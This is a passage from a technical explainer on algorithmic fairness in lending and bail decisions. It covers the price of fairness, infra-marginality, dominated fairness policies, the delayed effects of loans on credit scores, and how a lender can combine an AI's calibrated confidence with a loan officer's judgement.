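A lottery is also hard to justify to the people who lose it. An applicant with a score of 0.85 may learn that the lender refused her and accepted someone with 0.7. Under a threshold, the lender could at least tell her that everyone it accepted had a better score. After a lottery, it can only tell her that she had a higher chance and was unlucky. Someone who believes in claims thinks she was owed that chance and got it, but if she thinks she was owed the loan, the chance is a poor substitute for it.

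A lender that chooses between applicants by lottery gives those who lose a better answer if it publishes the odds in advance and lets applicants check the result than if it hides a random number inside its software, even if the odds are the same.

The lender has its best answer to a losing applicant when it really can't tell the applicants apart. In another version of their method, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different halves of the Swiss data. People whom every model ranked in the top quarter got places, and the others' chances depended on how many models ranked them there. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into a lottery among 15% of the people, and the success rate fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. Someone who lost the lottery could truthfully be told that equally good models had ranked her differently.

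This version does not help people whom all the models misjudge. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that there are more than 3.2 million equally good ways to fill ten places from 25 qualified candidates, but a set of equally accurate models may produce only a narrow range of them. Biases in the data can make every model rate the same qualified people as risky. In a country where credit files do not record rent, an applicant who has paid hers on time for years could score badly under all 11 models and never enter the draw.

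## Estimating what fairness costs, now and later

Equal acceptance rates reduced the lender's total from 56 to 50. The usual way to express such a loss is the *price of fairness*, the share of the best achievable utility that the decision maker gives up:

price of fairness = 1 − (best total with the constraint ÷ best total without it)

For the lender this is 10.7% under demographic parity, 9.8% under equal opportunity and 11.8% under equalized odds.

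These percentages depend on the baseline from which profit is measured. If the loan office costs 40 to run, equal acceptance rates (demographic parity) cut its profit from 16 to 10, a fall of 38%, though the lender still loses the same 6. The cost per changed decision doesn't depend on the baseline. Demographic parity adds 30 borrowers, of whom 21 are expected to repay, so the lender gives up about 0.29 in profit for each good borrower it would otherwise have refused. A regulator can compare that figure with the cost of helping the same people in another way.

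Both measures cover only a single round of loans. Repaying a loan may make someone a better prospect next time, and defaulting may make them a worse one, so the cost of fairness over several rounds can be very different.

### Broward County in 2017

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated what would be lost by making bail decisions fairer in Broward County, Florida. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants and trained a model to predict who would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. The model didn't use race, and adding race didn't make it more accurate.

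Every rule they compared detained 30% of defendants, the same share that COMPAS had scored as medium or high risk. They measured utility as the violent crime that detention prevents, minus the cost of detaining people. Because the number of detainees was fixed, that cost was the same under every rule, and they didn't have to decide how much detention is worth one prevented crime.

| Condition | Detainees whom the safety-maximising rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
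|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The safety-maximising rule, which uses one threshold for everybody, detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, the figures were 32% and 14%.

A rise of 9% is easier to judge as a number of people. If a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, including 40% of the black defendants and 18% of the white defendants, then about 545 of the 1,000 are black. Demographic parity then means releasing about 50 black defendants and instead detaining about 50 white defendants with lower risk scores. Suppose that 70 of the 700 people released under the original rule would commit a violent crime. The 9% rise is about six more such people, so each swap raises the chance of a violent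 crime by about 12 percentage points on average. In return, the court detains both groups at the same rate, but the number of people in jail doesn't fall.

The 4% figure depends on a judgement about which differences between defendants are legitimate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only the number of previous convictions as legitimate. If they had counted every factor in the model, the condition would not have changed any decisions, and the figure would have been zero. The three figures show that the loss from fairness can be substantial, but they all come from one county and one detention rate, so another court would need its own estimate.

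### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

The gap between 40% and 18% arises because black defendants in the data more often have high risk scores, partly because they have more previous arrests. Economists call the underlying problem *infra-marginality*. A threshold determines how the decision maker treats people at the margin, but detention and error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below it.

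A single threshold can give unequal acceptance rates even if the groups have the same average. Suppose everyone in one group has a 0.7 chance of repaying a loan, while in another group half have a 0.9 chance and half have a 0.5 chance. Both groups average 0.7, but a lender with a threshold of 0.75 accepts nobody in the first group and half of the second.

The same arithmetic can hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In each race, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official's tool sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the differences between white defendants and gives them all 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, and a single threshold of 30% detains some black defendants and no white ones. US lenders once did something similar when they judged applicants only by their neighbourhood,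 a practice known as *redlining*, which shut out creditworthy minority applicants. Infra-marginality is therefore a good defence of unequal rates only if the scores use equally good information about each group.

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested whether people accept this kind of defence. They asked 85 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, to rate versions of an invented cancer-detection system that served two races. Participants usually saw how accurate a model was when trained on data from each race alone. One version of the system gave both races the higher of these two accuracies, another gave both the average, and the third kept each race at its own accuracy.

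When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred versions that treated the races equally. When the models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the version that kept the difference. This preference was clearer when the race with lower accuracy had more training data, perhaps because a shortage of data couldn't explain the gap.

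Participants rated 95% accuracy for one race and 85% for the other as fairer than 95% for both, which is strange because nobody is worse off under the second option. They may have doubted that 95% for both was achievable or, as Tong and colleagues suggest, used the separate models as a reference point. The survey asked about accuracy, whereas infra-marginality in lending concerns who gets a loan. The results suggest that people care about the cause of a gap, but they are weak evidence about how refused applicants would judge a single threshold.

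### When everyone would prefer another policy

Giving up some utility for fairness may be justified if somebody benefits. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) argue that many fairness constraints don't meet even this condition. They study definitions of fairness that refer to what would have happened in other circumstances, using college admissions as their example. *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires a college to admit the same share of applicants from each race among those who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who wouldn't. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission if she had belonged to another race, even though her schooling and test scores might then have been different.

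They prove that policies meeting most of these definitions are almost always *strongly Pareto dominated*, meaning that the college could adopt another policy, within the same limit on places, that every stakeholder in a large class would strictly prefer. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, every definition they tested led to a policy that produced fewer graduates and a less diverse intake than another policy available to the college.

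For counterfactual equalized odds, the theorem has four conditions:

- The college can admit only a limited share of applicants.
- Stakeholders agree about whether admitting any given applicant is better than rejecting them, and they rank the applicants within each group in the same order. They may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups, for example because some care more about diversity.
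- Every group could contain applicants worth admitting.
- The utility of admitting an applicant varies continuously, whichever stakeholder's utility function we use, so no noticeable share of applicants has exactly the same value.

The result then holds for almost every joint distribution of applicants' characteristics and outcomes, meaning that a distribution picked at random has probability zero of being an exception.

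Two other definitions need additional conditions. *Conditional principal fairness* compares applicants who match on some characteristic and on how they would fare both with and without admission. The characteristic must have finitely many values, each possible in every group. *Path-specific fairness* blocks the influence of race along chosen causal routes, such as access to test preparation. It requires a characteristic with finitely many values, at least two of which are possible in every group. The utilities that an applicant would have under each race must also vary continuously together.

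The proof uses the fact that a policy is undominated only if it applies a threshold in each group. Counterfactual equalized odds requires equal admission rates among people who would graduate, so one group's threshold determines the others, and the number of places then fixes them all. With the thresholds fixed, the admission rates among people who wouldn't graduate can match only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that ordinary equalized odds has the same defect.

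Counterfactual fairness led to an even odder result in the admissions example, where the college had to admit everyone with the same probability. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to the average for all the people she might have been if her race had been different. Since nobody's chance is higher than hers, the average can equal hers only if all those people have the same chance as she does. If she could have had any test score had her race been different, this group includes everyone of the other race. Applying the argument again to one of them extends the result to everyone of her own race. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race doesn't affect, it could select by age but by nothing else. The argument fails if a change of race would move every score by the same fixed amount, but real effects are unlikely to be so uniform.

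*Counterfactual predictive parity* is less demanding. It requires would-be graduates to make up the same share of rejected applicants in each race, and an undominated policy can sometimes satisfy it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that no undominated policy can satisfy it in one common case, where the group the college wants to help has a lower average chance of graduating and both groups' chances follow beta distributions of a similar kind.

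The lending example also has a dominated policy, although the theorem doesn't cover this example because it uses banded probabilities and has no limit on loans. Equalized odds earned the lender less than demographic parity did, led to more refusals, and gave nobody a better chance of a loan.

Demographic parity itself isn't dominated in the example. Someone who thinks each loan to group B is worth an extra 0.3 would choose parity over the lender's best rule. The theorem wouldn't apply to this disagreement, because the lender would rather refuse a person at 0.7 in B and the other person would rather accept them, which breaks the second condition. It applies more naturally to a bank that can't fund all its profitable applicants, where everyone agrees that each loan is worth making if funds allow.

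The class of stakeholders also leaves out anyone who cares about equality between groups for its own sake. Every utility function in the theorem assigns a value to each admitted applicant and adds up the values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a planner who subtracts a penalty for the gap between groups, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues do in their work on rides to court. Such a planner might knowingly choose a policy with fewer graduates and less diversity, and would have to explain why the smaller gap was worth it.

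### Faulty records and missing harms

Estimates of the price of fairness are wrong if the records behind them are wrong. Suppose the 30 people at 0.7 in group B actually repay at a rate of 0.8, and the lender underestimates them because their credit files omit rent payments. Each loan to them earns 0.2, so equal acceptance rates would raise the lender's total by 6, although the lender predicted a loss of 6. If the lender keeps refusing these applicants, it may never discover the mistake.

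*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* contains a more general version of this argument. If a bank systematically underestimates a group's scores, it lends to too few people in that group, so requiring it to lend to more of them is more likely to help.

The Broward County data count reoffending only when it leads to an arrest. If police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest a larger share of the black defendants who reoffend than of the white ones, and the data will understate the risk that white defendants pose. Detaining more white defendants and fewer black ones would then reduce safety by less than the estimates imply. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that this is less of a problem for serious crimes, citing evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is similar to that in victims' reports and offenders' own accounts.

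Faulty records alone don't justify requiring equal rates, because the lender may be able to correct them. If it learns that people recorded as having a 0.7 chance of repaying actually have a 0.8 chance, it can correct the estimate, and they will then pass the ordinary threshold of 0.75. An equal-rates constraint is more useful when the lender has good reason to think it underestimates group B's chances of repaying but can't tell by how much or which applicants it has misjudged.

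The other common reply is that the utility function leaves out harm to the people decided about. The Broward County estimates treat every detention as equally bad, but jailing the only carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone without dependants. In the lending example, using the values Hertweck and colleagues propose, an applicant at 0.7 is 6.2 better off with a loan than with a refusal. Even a small weight on applicants' welfare would therefore turn the loss of 6 into a gain.

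This reply is stronger against the lender's cost estimate than against the theorem about dominated policies. If all stakeholders agree to count the harm, their utility functions change, and the theorem applies to the new ones. The theorem fails only if the stakeholders still disagree about which applicants are worth accepting.

Sometimes the decision maker can reduce the harm directly. A court that orders community supervision instead of jail does less harm when it misjudges someone, which makes unequal error rates less serious without requiring different thresholds.

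### Loans that lower credit scores

A fairness condition can also hurt the group it favours. In the model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. The expected change from a loan is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

which is positive when p is above 2/3. People between 0.67 and the lender's break-even point of 0.75 lose the lender money but benefit on average. An applicant at 0.7 gains an expected 7.5 points, while one at 0.5 loses 37.5.

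As a lender accepts more people in a group, starting with the most promising, the group's average score first rises and then falls. If the lender's break-even point is above the borrowers', as it is here, a lender maximising profit stops while the average is still rising, so the group never ends up worse off than with no loans. A fairness condition can make the lender continue past the point where the average peaks.

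This is most likely when the favoured group is small. Suppose group A has 900 applicants, in the same proportions as before, and the 60 weakest applicants in B are all at 0.5. Starting from acceptance rates of 40%, raising both rates by one point adds nine loans in A that earn 0.4 each and one loan in B that loses 1. The lender gains 2.6, so under demographic parity it keeps raising both rates until they reach 70%. It then lends to 30 people in B whose scores will fall by 37.5 points on average. The average score in B rises by 7.5 points, compared with 18.75 under the lender's original rule.

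The paper also tests the model on credit scores from 2003 for black and white Americans. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of the black group. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, the bank lent more cautiously and the average did not fall. Equal opportunity didn't lower the average in either case, but it isn't always the safer choice. If a disadvantaged group has a few excellent borrowers and many risky ones, the original rule may already accept a larger share of its repayers than of the other group's. Equal opportunity could then require fewer loans to the disadvantaged group.

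A lender that wants to help group B can avoid these problems by aiming to raise B's scores directly. It decides how much profit it is willing to lose, then lends to people in B, starting with those most likely to repay, until it reaches that limit or the next loan would lower the average score. With a limit of 6, the lender in the original example would accept the 30 people at 0.7 and stop. Demographic parity gives the same result, but this method doesn't depend on how many people in A get loans. The lender does need a good forecast of how loans affect scores.

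### The worst case and the long run

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines the price of fairness as the largest share of utility that a constraint could remove in any population. The constraint limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the decisions take effect. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can be close to 100% when the permitted gap is close to zero and the decision maker has only one round, even if the two groups' scores are distributed almost identically.

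A simple case shows how requiring fairness can cause such a large loss even when the groups are similar. Suppose groups A and B have the same average score, and the only people whose scores would rise with a loan are a few profitable applicants in A. Lending to them raises A's average but not B's. If the lender must keep the averages exactly equal and won't make loans it expects to harm the borrower, it can't lend to anyone.

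The worst case shows how much a badly chosen constraint could cost a lender, but it is little guide to what a typical lender would lose. Jabbari and Wang also show that fairness can cost the lender little over many rounds. They use the term *investment candidates* for people like the applicants at 0.7, who lose the lender money but gain from a loan on average. They analyse a policy of lending, in both groups, to profitable applicants and investment candidates who have repaid every previous loan. Most of these borrowers eventually reach the maximum score, where they always repay. The early losses then become a tiny part of the lender's total, and the gap between the groups narrows.

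The theorem makes two strong assumptions: everyone who gets a loan has a very small chance of defaulting, and each repayment cuts that chance to at most a third of what it was. Applicants with a score of 0.7 default 30% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A second theorem drops both assumptions and shows that fairness loses no utility, but it requires that the lender observe many loans to each person before updating their score, and that loans raise scores on average.

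Neither policy ever lends to people whose scores would fall, so the permitted gap has to be large enough to leave them out. In the example, these are the people at 0.5, 30 in group B and 10 in group A.

Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives, including one that maximised profit in each round. It did so even though the simulated population violated the assumption about how quickly defaults become rarer. The result depends on a long horizon, so a lender that needs the money this year has less reason to accept early losses.

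### Two rounds of lending

The original 200 applicants show how a shorter horizon can be enough. Suppose everyone applies again next year and the lender keeps its thresholds. Borrowers who repaid have moved up one band, or stayed at 0.9 if they were already there. Borrowers who defaulted have dropped to 0.5, and people the lender refused have stayed in the same band.

Under demographic parity, the lender also lends to the 30 people in B whose chance of repaying is 0.7. Of these, 21 repay, and their chance rises to 0.85. Lending to them again earns 0.4 each, or 8.4 in total, which is more than the 6 the lender lost in the first round. If the lender had refused them, they would still be at 0.7 and it would refuse them again.

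| | Lender's best one-round rule | Demographic parity in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's total, first round | 56 | 50 |
| Lender's total, second round | 57.9 | 66.3 |
| Lender's total, both rounds | 113.9 | 116.3 |
| Second-round acceptance rate in A | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Second-round acceptance rate in B | 35% | 56% |

By the second round, the fairer policy is better for both the lender and group B. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, work out in general when this happens. They compare policies that give different weights to the lender's loss and to fairness, measuring how each performs on the population that its own decisions have produced.

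A loan to somebody exactly at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average today. If the borrower's probability of repaying will be p⁺ after a repayment, the expected gain from the next loan is

loss on a default × (p⁺ − break-even probability)

With the lender's numbers, the gain is 3 × (0.85 − 0.75) = 0.3. It is positive whenever repaying one loan makes a borrower at the break-even point more likely to repay the next.

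Suppose this holds in the disadvantaged group and fairness means reducing the refusal rate of the worst-off group. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if a policy gives fairness no weight, or too little, some policy that gives it more weight will later do at least as well for both the lender and the worst-off group, and strictly better for one of them. The proof assumes that the chance of repayment rises continuously with the score, that every score occurs in both groups, and that a refusal never raises anyone's score.

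If fairness instead means closing the gap between the groups, the lender may refuse more people in the better-off group and lose the later gains from lending to them. For the result to hold, the lender must then also gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the other, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

The difference mattered in simulations based on US credit scores, where white applicants were 88% of the population. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that a default lowers a score by 150 points and costs the lender five times what a repayment earns. When repayment raised a score by 37.5, 75 or 150 points, the smallest weight on fairness that avoided a needless loss under the worst-off measure was about 0.09, 0.19 or 0.27 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 or 550, while the threshold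 for white applicants stayed the same. When the aim was instead to close the gap, and repayment raised a score by 75 points, the lender had to refuse more white applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

These results are consistent with the finding that demographic parity can harm a group. A threshold slightly below the lender's break-even point adds borrowers who benefit on average, but a much lower threshold adds borrowers who are likely to default.

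A lender should also judge later results by profit, not accuracy. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repayment never raised a score. As the lender accepted more Black applicants, many defaulted and their scores fell. The measured accuracy of its later decisions improved because refusing these people was more often correct, even though the lender had made them worse off.

The later gains also depend less on fairness than they seem to. Valdrighi and colleagues compare only policies that were efficient in the first round, which excludes lowering the threshold for everyone. In the two-round example, lending to the 20 people at 0.7 in group A costs 4 in the first round and brings in 5.6 in the second. A lender that accepted everyone at 0.7 in both groups would make 117.9 over the two rounds, more than under either policy in the table. A far-sighted lender with no interest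 in fairness would therefore choose a single lower threshold for both groups. This would raise B's acceptance rate as much as demographic parity does and avoid treating equally good applicants differently, but it would leave a gap of about 20 points between the groups in both rounds.

All of these gains depend on the borrowers coming back. Once the 21 people in B have repaid, other banks will want to lend to them too. If fewer than about 71% of them return, the lender doesn't recover the 6 it lost on the first loans, and its competitors get part of the benefit.

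## Combining the AI's confidence with the human's judgement

So far, the lender has acted on a single probability for each applicant. In a real bank, a loan officer sees the AI's figure and also forms her own opinion. For example, the applicant may have told her the reason for a gap in his work history that his credit file shows only as missing income. If her opinion contains information that the AI lacks, a policy that uses both can earn more than one that uses either alone. Using both can also change which policy a fairness condition selects, and the change is not always an improvement.

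### Policies that use two estimates

Let b be the AI confidence and h the human confidence, which is the officer's own estimate before she sees b. People's confidence tends to come in a few distinct levels, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez let h take values such as low, medium and high. The best decision depends on the *joint probability*, the share of good outcomes among cases with a given pair of values:

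q(h, b) = P(Y = 1 | h, b)

The lender maximises average utility by accepting everyone whose q is above the break-even probability of 0.75.

The officer doesn't know q. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that a rational decision maker will treat both estimates as evidence in the applicant's favour. If she would lend when both are 0.7, she would also lend if both were 0.8 and nothing else had changed. A policy that always works this way is *monotone*. With d for the probability of acceptance,

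d(h, b) ≤ d(h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

"Rational" is a strong word for monotonicity, because an officer who knew q for every pair would follow q, even where q fell as the AI's confidence rose. Monotonicity better describes someone who takes the AI's stated confidence at face value and has no past results to correct it with.

### How calibrated advice can mislead

Jessica Hullman, who writes about calibration and decision-making, points out that a bank could automate the job of an officer who knew only the AI's calibrated figure. An officer who also has her own opinion divides the people with each AI score into smaller groups, and a figure that is right on average for everyone with that score may be wrong for each group.

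Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the AI can be perfectly calibrated, and higher human confidence can go with better outcomes, while every monotone policy still does worse than the best policy. The simplest example in their proof uses three levels of each kind of confidence. Here it is with probabilities chosen to suit the lender and 100 applicants in each occupied cell:

| Officer's confidence | AI reports 0.7 | AI reports 0.75 | AI reports 0.9 |
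|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | – | – |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.9 | – |
| High | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The AI is calibrated, since the average in each column equals the figure it reports. The officer's confidence is informative too, because the repayment rate rises from 0.6 to 0.75 to 0.8 as she becomes more confident.

The best policy lends to the three cells at 0.9 and makes 180. It has to accept people at an AI score of 0.75 when the officer's confidence is medium and refuse them when it is high. A monotone policy can't do that, so the best one accepts all four cells at the lower right, including the bad one, and makes 120. A lender who used only the AI's score, or only the officer's confidence, would make 60.

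Such a reversal could easily happen in practice. Suppose the AI gives 0.75 to self-employed people with uneven incomes, and the officer is impressed by those who have just bought new equipment. If many of them bought it on credit that their files don't yet show, she will be most confident about the worst risks in this set, even though her confidence is a good guide elsewhere.

A more accurate model might not help. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the same failure can occur even when the AI reports the exact probability given all of its data, because the officer's opinion also depends on things outside that data.

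### Human alignment

The problem disappears if q never falls when h and b rise, a property that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call *human alignment*. If q reaches the break-even point at one pair of values, it also does so at every pair that is at least as high in both. Accepting everyone above break-even is then a monotone policy. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that this policy sets a threshold on the AI's confidence for each level of human confidence. The officer might lend at an AI confidence of 0.7 when she is confident herself and require 0.85 when she isn't.

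Alignment only ensures that a monotone policy can make full use of whatever information the two estimates contain. It doesn't require the officer and the AI to agree, or the AI to be calibrated. An AI that reported the same number for everyone would be useless, but it would still be aligned with any officer whose confidence was a good guide to repayment.

Real systems will be aligned only approximately. Suppose that no reversal in q is larger than α, after setting aside at most a share α/2 of the cases at each level of human confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that some monotone policy then comes within

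α × (gain + 1.5 × loss)

of the best average utility, where gain and loss are the quantities in the break-even formula. For the lender this is 5.5α per applicant. The bound can be very loose. The largest reversal in the table is 0.3, which gives a bound of 1.65 per applicant, but the best monotone policy loses only 0.1 per applicant.

### Calibrating within each level of confidence

One way to achieve alignment is *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be calibrated in many groups at once. Computer scientists developed it to make predictions fairer, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists it among the methods that cover intersecting groups, such as people of a particular race and sex. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez instead treat each level of human confidence as a group:

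P(Y = 1 | b = v, h) = v for every h and v

The joint probability is then b. A higher b means a better applicant whatever the officer thinks, so the AI is aligned. If the calibration error within each level is at most α/2, the AI is aligned to within α.

The officer must record her estimate before the AI reports its own. To set the system up, a designer takes past cases in which officers had high confidence, sorts them by the AI's original figure and divides them into bins of equal size. The AI's new figure for each bin is the share of people in it who repaid. The designer then repeats this for the other confidence levels. In the table, the recalibrated AI would report either 0.6 or 0.9 for each applicant, and an officer with a threshold of 0.75 would make the full 180.

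Once the AI's figure takes account of the officer's opinion, the best policy doesn't use that opinion again, so her contribution is what she tells the system beforehand. If she sees 0.78 and refuses because of her doubts, she counts those doubts twice. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a good monotone policy exists, but they don't prove that she will find it.

The method also needs a lot of data. The designer needs about 210 outcomes to estimate a repayment rate near 0.75 with a standard error of 0.03. Three levels of human confidence with five bins each would require about 3,100 outcomes, and more if one level is rare. A bank also has few outcomes for the kinds of applicants its officers usually refuse. Hullman doubts whether multicalibration is realistic in many settings that involve predictions about people.

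The officer's confidence may also change once she starts working with the AI. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's confidence, and the effect could persist after the AI stopped giving advice. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the effect. An officer who has come to think like the AI has less to add, and a system calibrated to her earlier opinions may no longer fit her current ones.

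### Evidence from people using AI advice

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on 15,063 predictions from an existing dataset, made by 471 Americans who had been told that the AI's advice was 80% accurate. The participants did four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm in online comments, recognising cities from photographs, and guessing from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their confidence before and after seeing the AI's. The "AI" was built from other people's answers, with some noise added.

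In all four tasks, participants raised their confidence more when the AI's confidence was higher, whatever they had thought at first. This supports the assumption that people use advice monotonically.

The evidence that alignment improves decisions is weaker. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured how well each set of confidence values ranked the cases, using the chance that a random positive case scored higher than a random negative one. People with AI advice did better than people without it in every task, but they beat the AI alone only in the cities task, which had the best alignment. That result fits the theory, but the other tasks don't follow the same pattern. The census task had by far the worst alignment, with a largest reversal of 0.298, yet people with advice almost equalled the AI (79.9% against 80.0%). In the painting task, the largest reversal was only 0.058, but people with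 advice were further behind the AI (82.0% against 86.7%). Because the four tasks differ in many other ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for an experiment that varied alignment within a single task.

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. An AI, calibrated by design, then showed the player its probability that the card was red, and the player could change the guess.

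To reduce alignment in one group, the researchers skewed the visible cards towards the AI's estimate. If the pile had more red cards than the AI's estimate implied, players saw too few of them. Among games with the same AI estimate, players therefore tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely. The largest reversal was 0.2 in this group, compared with 0.06 and 0.1 in two better-aligned groups.

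Alignment mattered most when the player's first guess was not the best one. In those cases, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often than the misaligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. When the first guess was already the best, they did one or two points worse.

The theorem about monotone policies explains little of this difference, because the best monotone policy was almost as accurate in the misaligned group as in the others. A more likely explanation is that the skewed cards led players to make the same mistakes as the AI, so its advice seldom gave them a reason to reconsider.

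A fourth group saw the same skewed cards but received AI figures that the researchers had recalibrated for each level of confidence using data from 302 other participants. The largest reversal fell from 0.2 to 0.12. Players chose the best final guess about two points more often, but the evidence for this was strong only in games where their first guess had been right. Multicalibration helped, but much less than starting with a well-aligned AI.

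Alignment may also make a good policy easier to learn. With four levels of human confidence and 13 possible AI figures, someone who assumes nothing about q has to learn about 52 pairs separately. Under alignment there are only four thresholds to find. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured the total utility lost while learning over T decisions. Without alignment, in the worst case this grows at least in proportion to

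√(number of human levels × number of AI figures × T)

Under perfect alignment, they give a method whose losses grow no faster than

√(number of human levels × T × log T)

so it no longer matters how many figures the AI can report. They then simulated learning on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Methods that looked for thresholds lost less than one that treated each pair separately, except in the census task, where the outcome rate often fell as the AI's confidence rose. The theory assumes that the learner sees the outcome after every decision, which a lender does not.

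### A fair rule for two estimates

None of this work on alignment includes a fairness condition for the people decided about, but adding one is fairly simple. The theorem that Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved about group-specific thresholds holds whatever information the probabilities are based on, so it also applies to the joint probability. The lender calculates this separately for each group g:

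q(h, b, g) = P(Y = 1 | h, b, G = g)

The best rule under demographic parity accepts people in group g whose joint probability q is above that group's threshold, with a lottery at the threshold if necessary. If alignment holds within each group, q rises with both estimates in that group, so the rule is monotone within groups. It isn't monotone across groups, since an applicant in A may be refused even though both estimates are higher for her than for an accepted applicant in B.

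This conclusion is an inference from the two results. Neither Corbett-Davies and colleagues nor Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez state it, and no experiment described here has tested it.

Alignment among all applicants together isn't enough. Suppose the AI gives a confidence of 0.75 to 80 people in group A and 20 in group B, and the officer is confident about half of each group. She judges people in A well but misreads people in B, whom she meets less often.

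| Repayment rate | Officer unsure | Officer confident |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Group B | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Everyone | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The AI is calibrated in both groups. Among all applicants together, those the officer is confident about repay more often than the others, but in B they repay less often. If the lender accepts everyone she is confident about, it makes 22. In B, it accepts ten people who repay at a rate of 0.7 and refuses ten who repay at 0.8. Reversing those decisions would raise the total to 26.

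Calibrating by human confidence alone doesn't solve this, because the AI would report 0.64 or 0.86 and the lender would make the same mistakes. The AI has to be calibrated for each combination of group and human confidence:

P(Y = 1 | b = v, h, G = g) = v

It would then report 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7, and the fair rule would only have to compare b with the threshold for the applicant's group.

This kind of calibration can benefit even a lender that doesn't adopt a fairness condition. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that if the same score means different risks in different groups, a decision maker who wants to predict the outcome has an incentive to treat the groups differently. In a study of motor insurance, *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) found that multicalibration improved the premiums' performance, whereas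 imposing fairness generally made them less accurate. The lender should likewise expect to lose money by moving its thresholds, but not by calibrating the scores.

The main obstacle is again getting enough data. Two groups, three levels of human confidence and five bins make 30 cells, which take about 6,200 outcomes to fill. If only a tenth of borrowers belong to B, the lender needs about 31,000 borrowers to fill B's cells. The AI also must use the applicant's group to calculate the score, which in the US probably raises the same legal problem as group-specific thresholds.

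### When the officer knows more

Suppose that, among the original 200 applicants, the officer can tell which of the people at 0.7 are better risks. In each group, half of those at 0.7 repay at a rate of 0.8 and half at 0.6. Her opinion adds no information about the other bands. Alignment holds in both groups, so the best rules are monotone within each group.

A loan at 0.8 earns 0.2 on average and a loan at 0.6 loses 0.6. Without a fairness condition, the lender now accepts the people at 0.8, 10 in A and 15 in B, which raises its total from 56 to 61.

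| Information and policy | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Lender's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only, no fairness condition | 70 | 40 | 56 |
| AI only, demographic parity | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| AI and officer, no fairness condition | 80 | 55 | 61 |
| AI and officer, demographic parity | 55 | 55 | 53 |
| AI and officer, also accept everyone at 0.6 in B | 80 | 70 | 52 |

With the AI alone, the lender achieved demographic parity by lending to 30 more people in B. With the officer's help, the best parity rule levels down instead. It accepts the same people in B as the rule without a fairness condition, but refuses 25 profitable applicants in A, ten at 0.8 and 15 of the 30 at 0.85.

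This is because the AI had averaged good and bad risks. Once the officer has identified the people at 0.8, the next-best people in B are at 0.6, and a loan to one of them loses more than the matching loan in A earns. In terms of the Lagrange multiplier, the thresholds are now 0.85 for A, with a lottery, and 0.65 for B.

Better information can't reduce the lender's best total under parity, because the lender could always ignore the officer and still get a total of 50. But the extra 3 comes from making fewer loans. Each group gets 15 fewer than under the parity rule based on the AI alone.

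Equal opportunity has the same problem. The lender does best by refusing, in A, all ten people at 0.8 and about ten at 0.85, for a total of about 55.1. Again, nobody in B gains.

A lender that rules out levelling down now also has to choose a baseline, the minimum acceptance rate for A. If the baseline is the 70% that A had with the AI alone, parity gives a total of 50. If it is the 80% that the officer's information makes profitable, parity also requires lending to ten people at 0.5 in B, and the total is 42.

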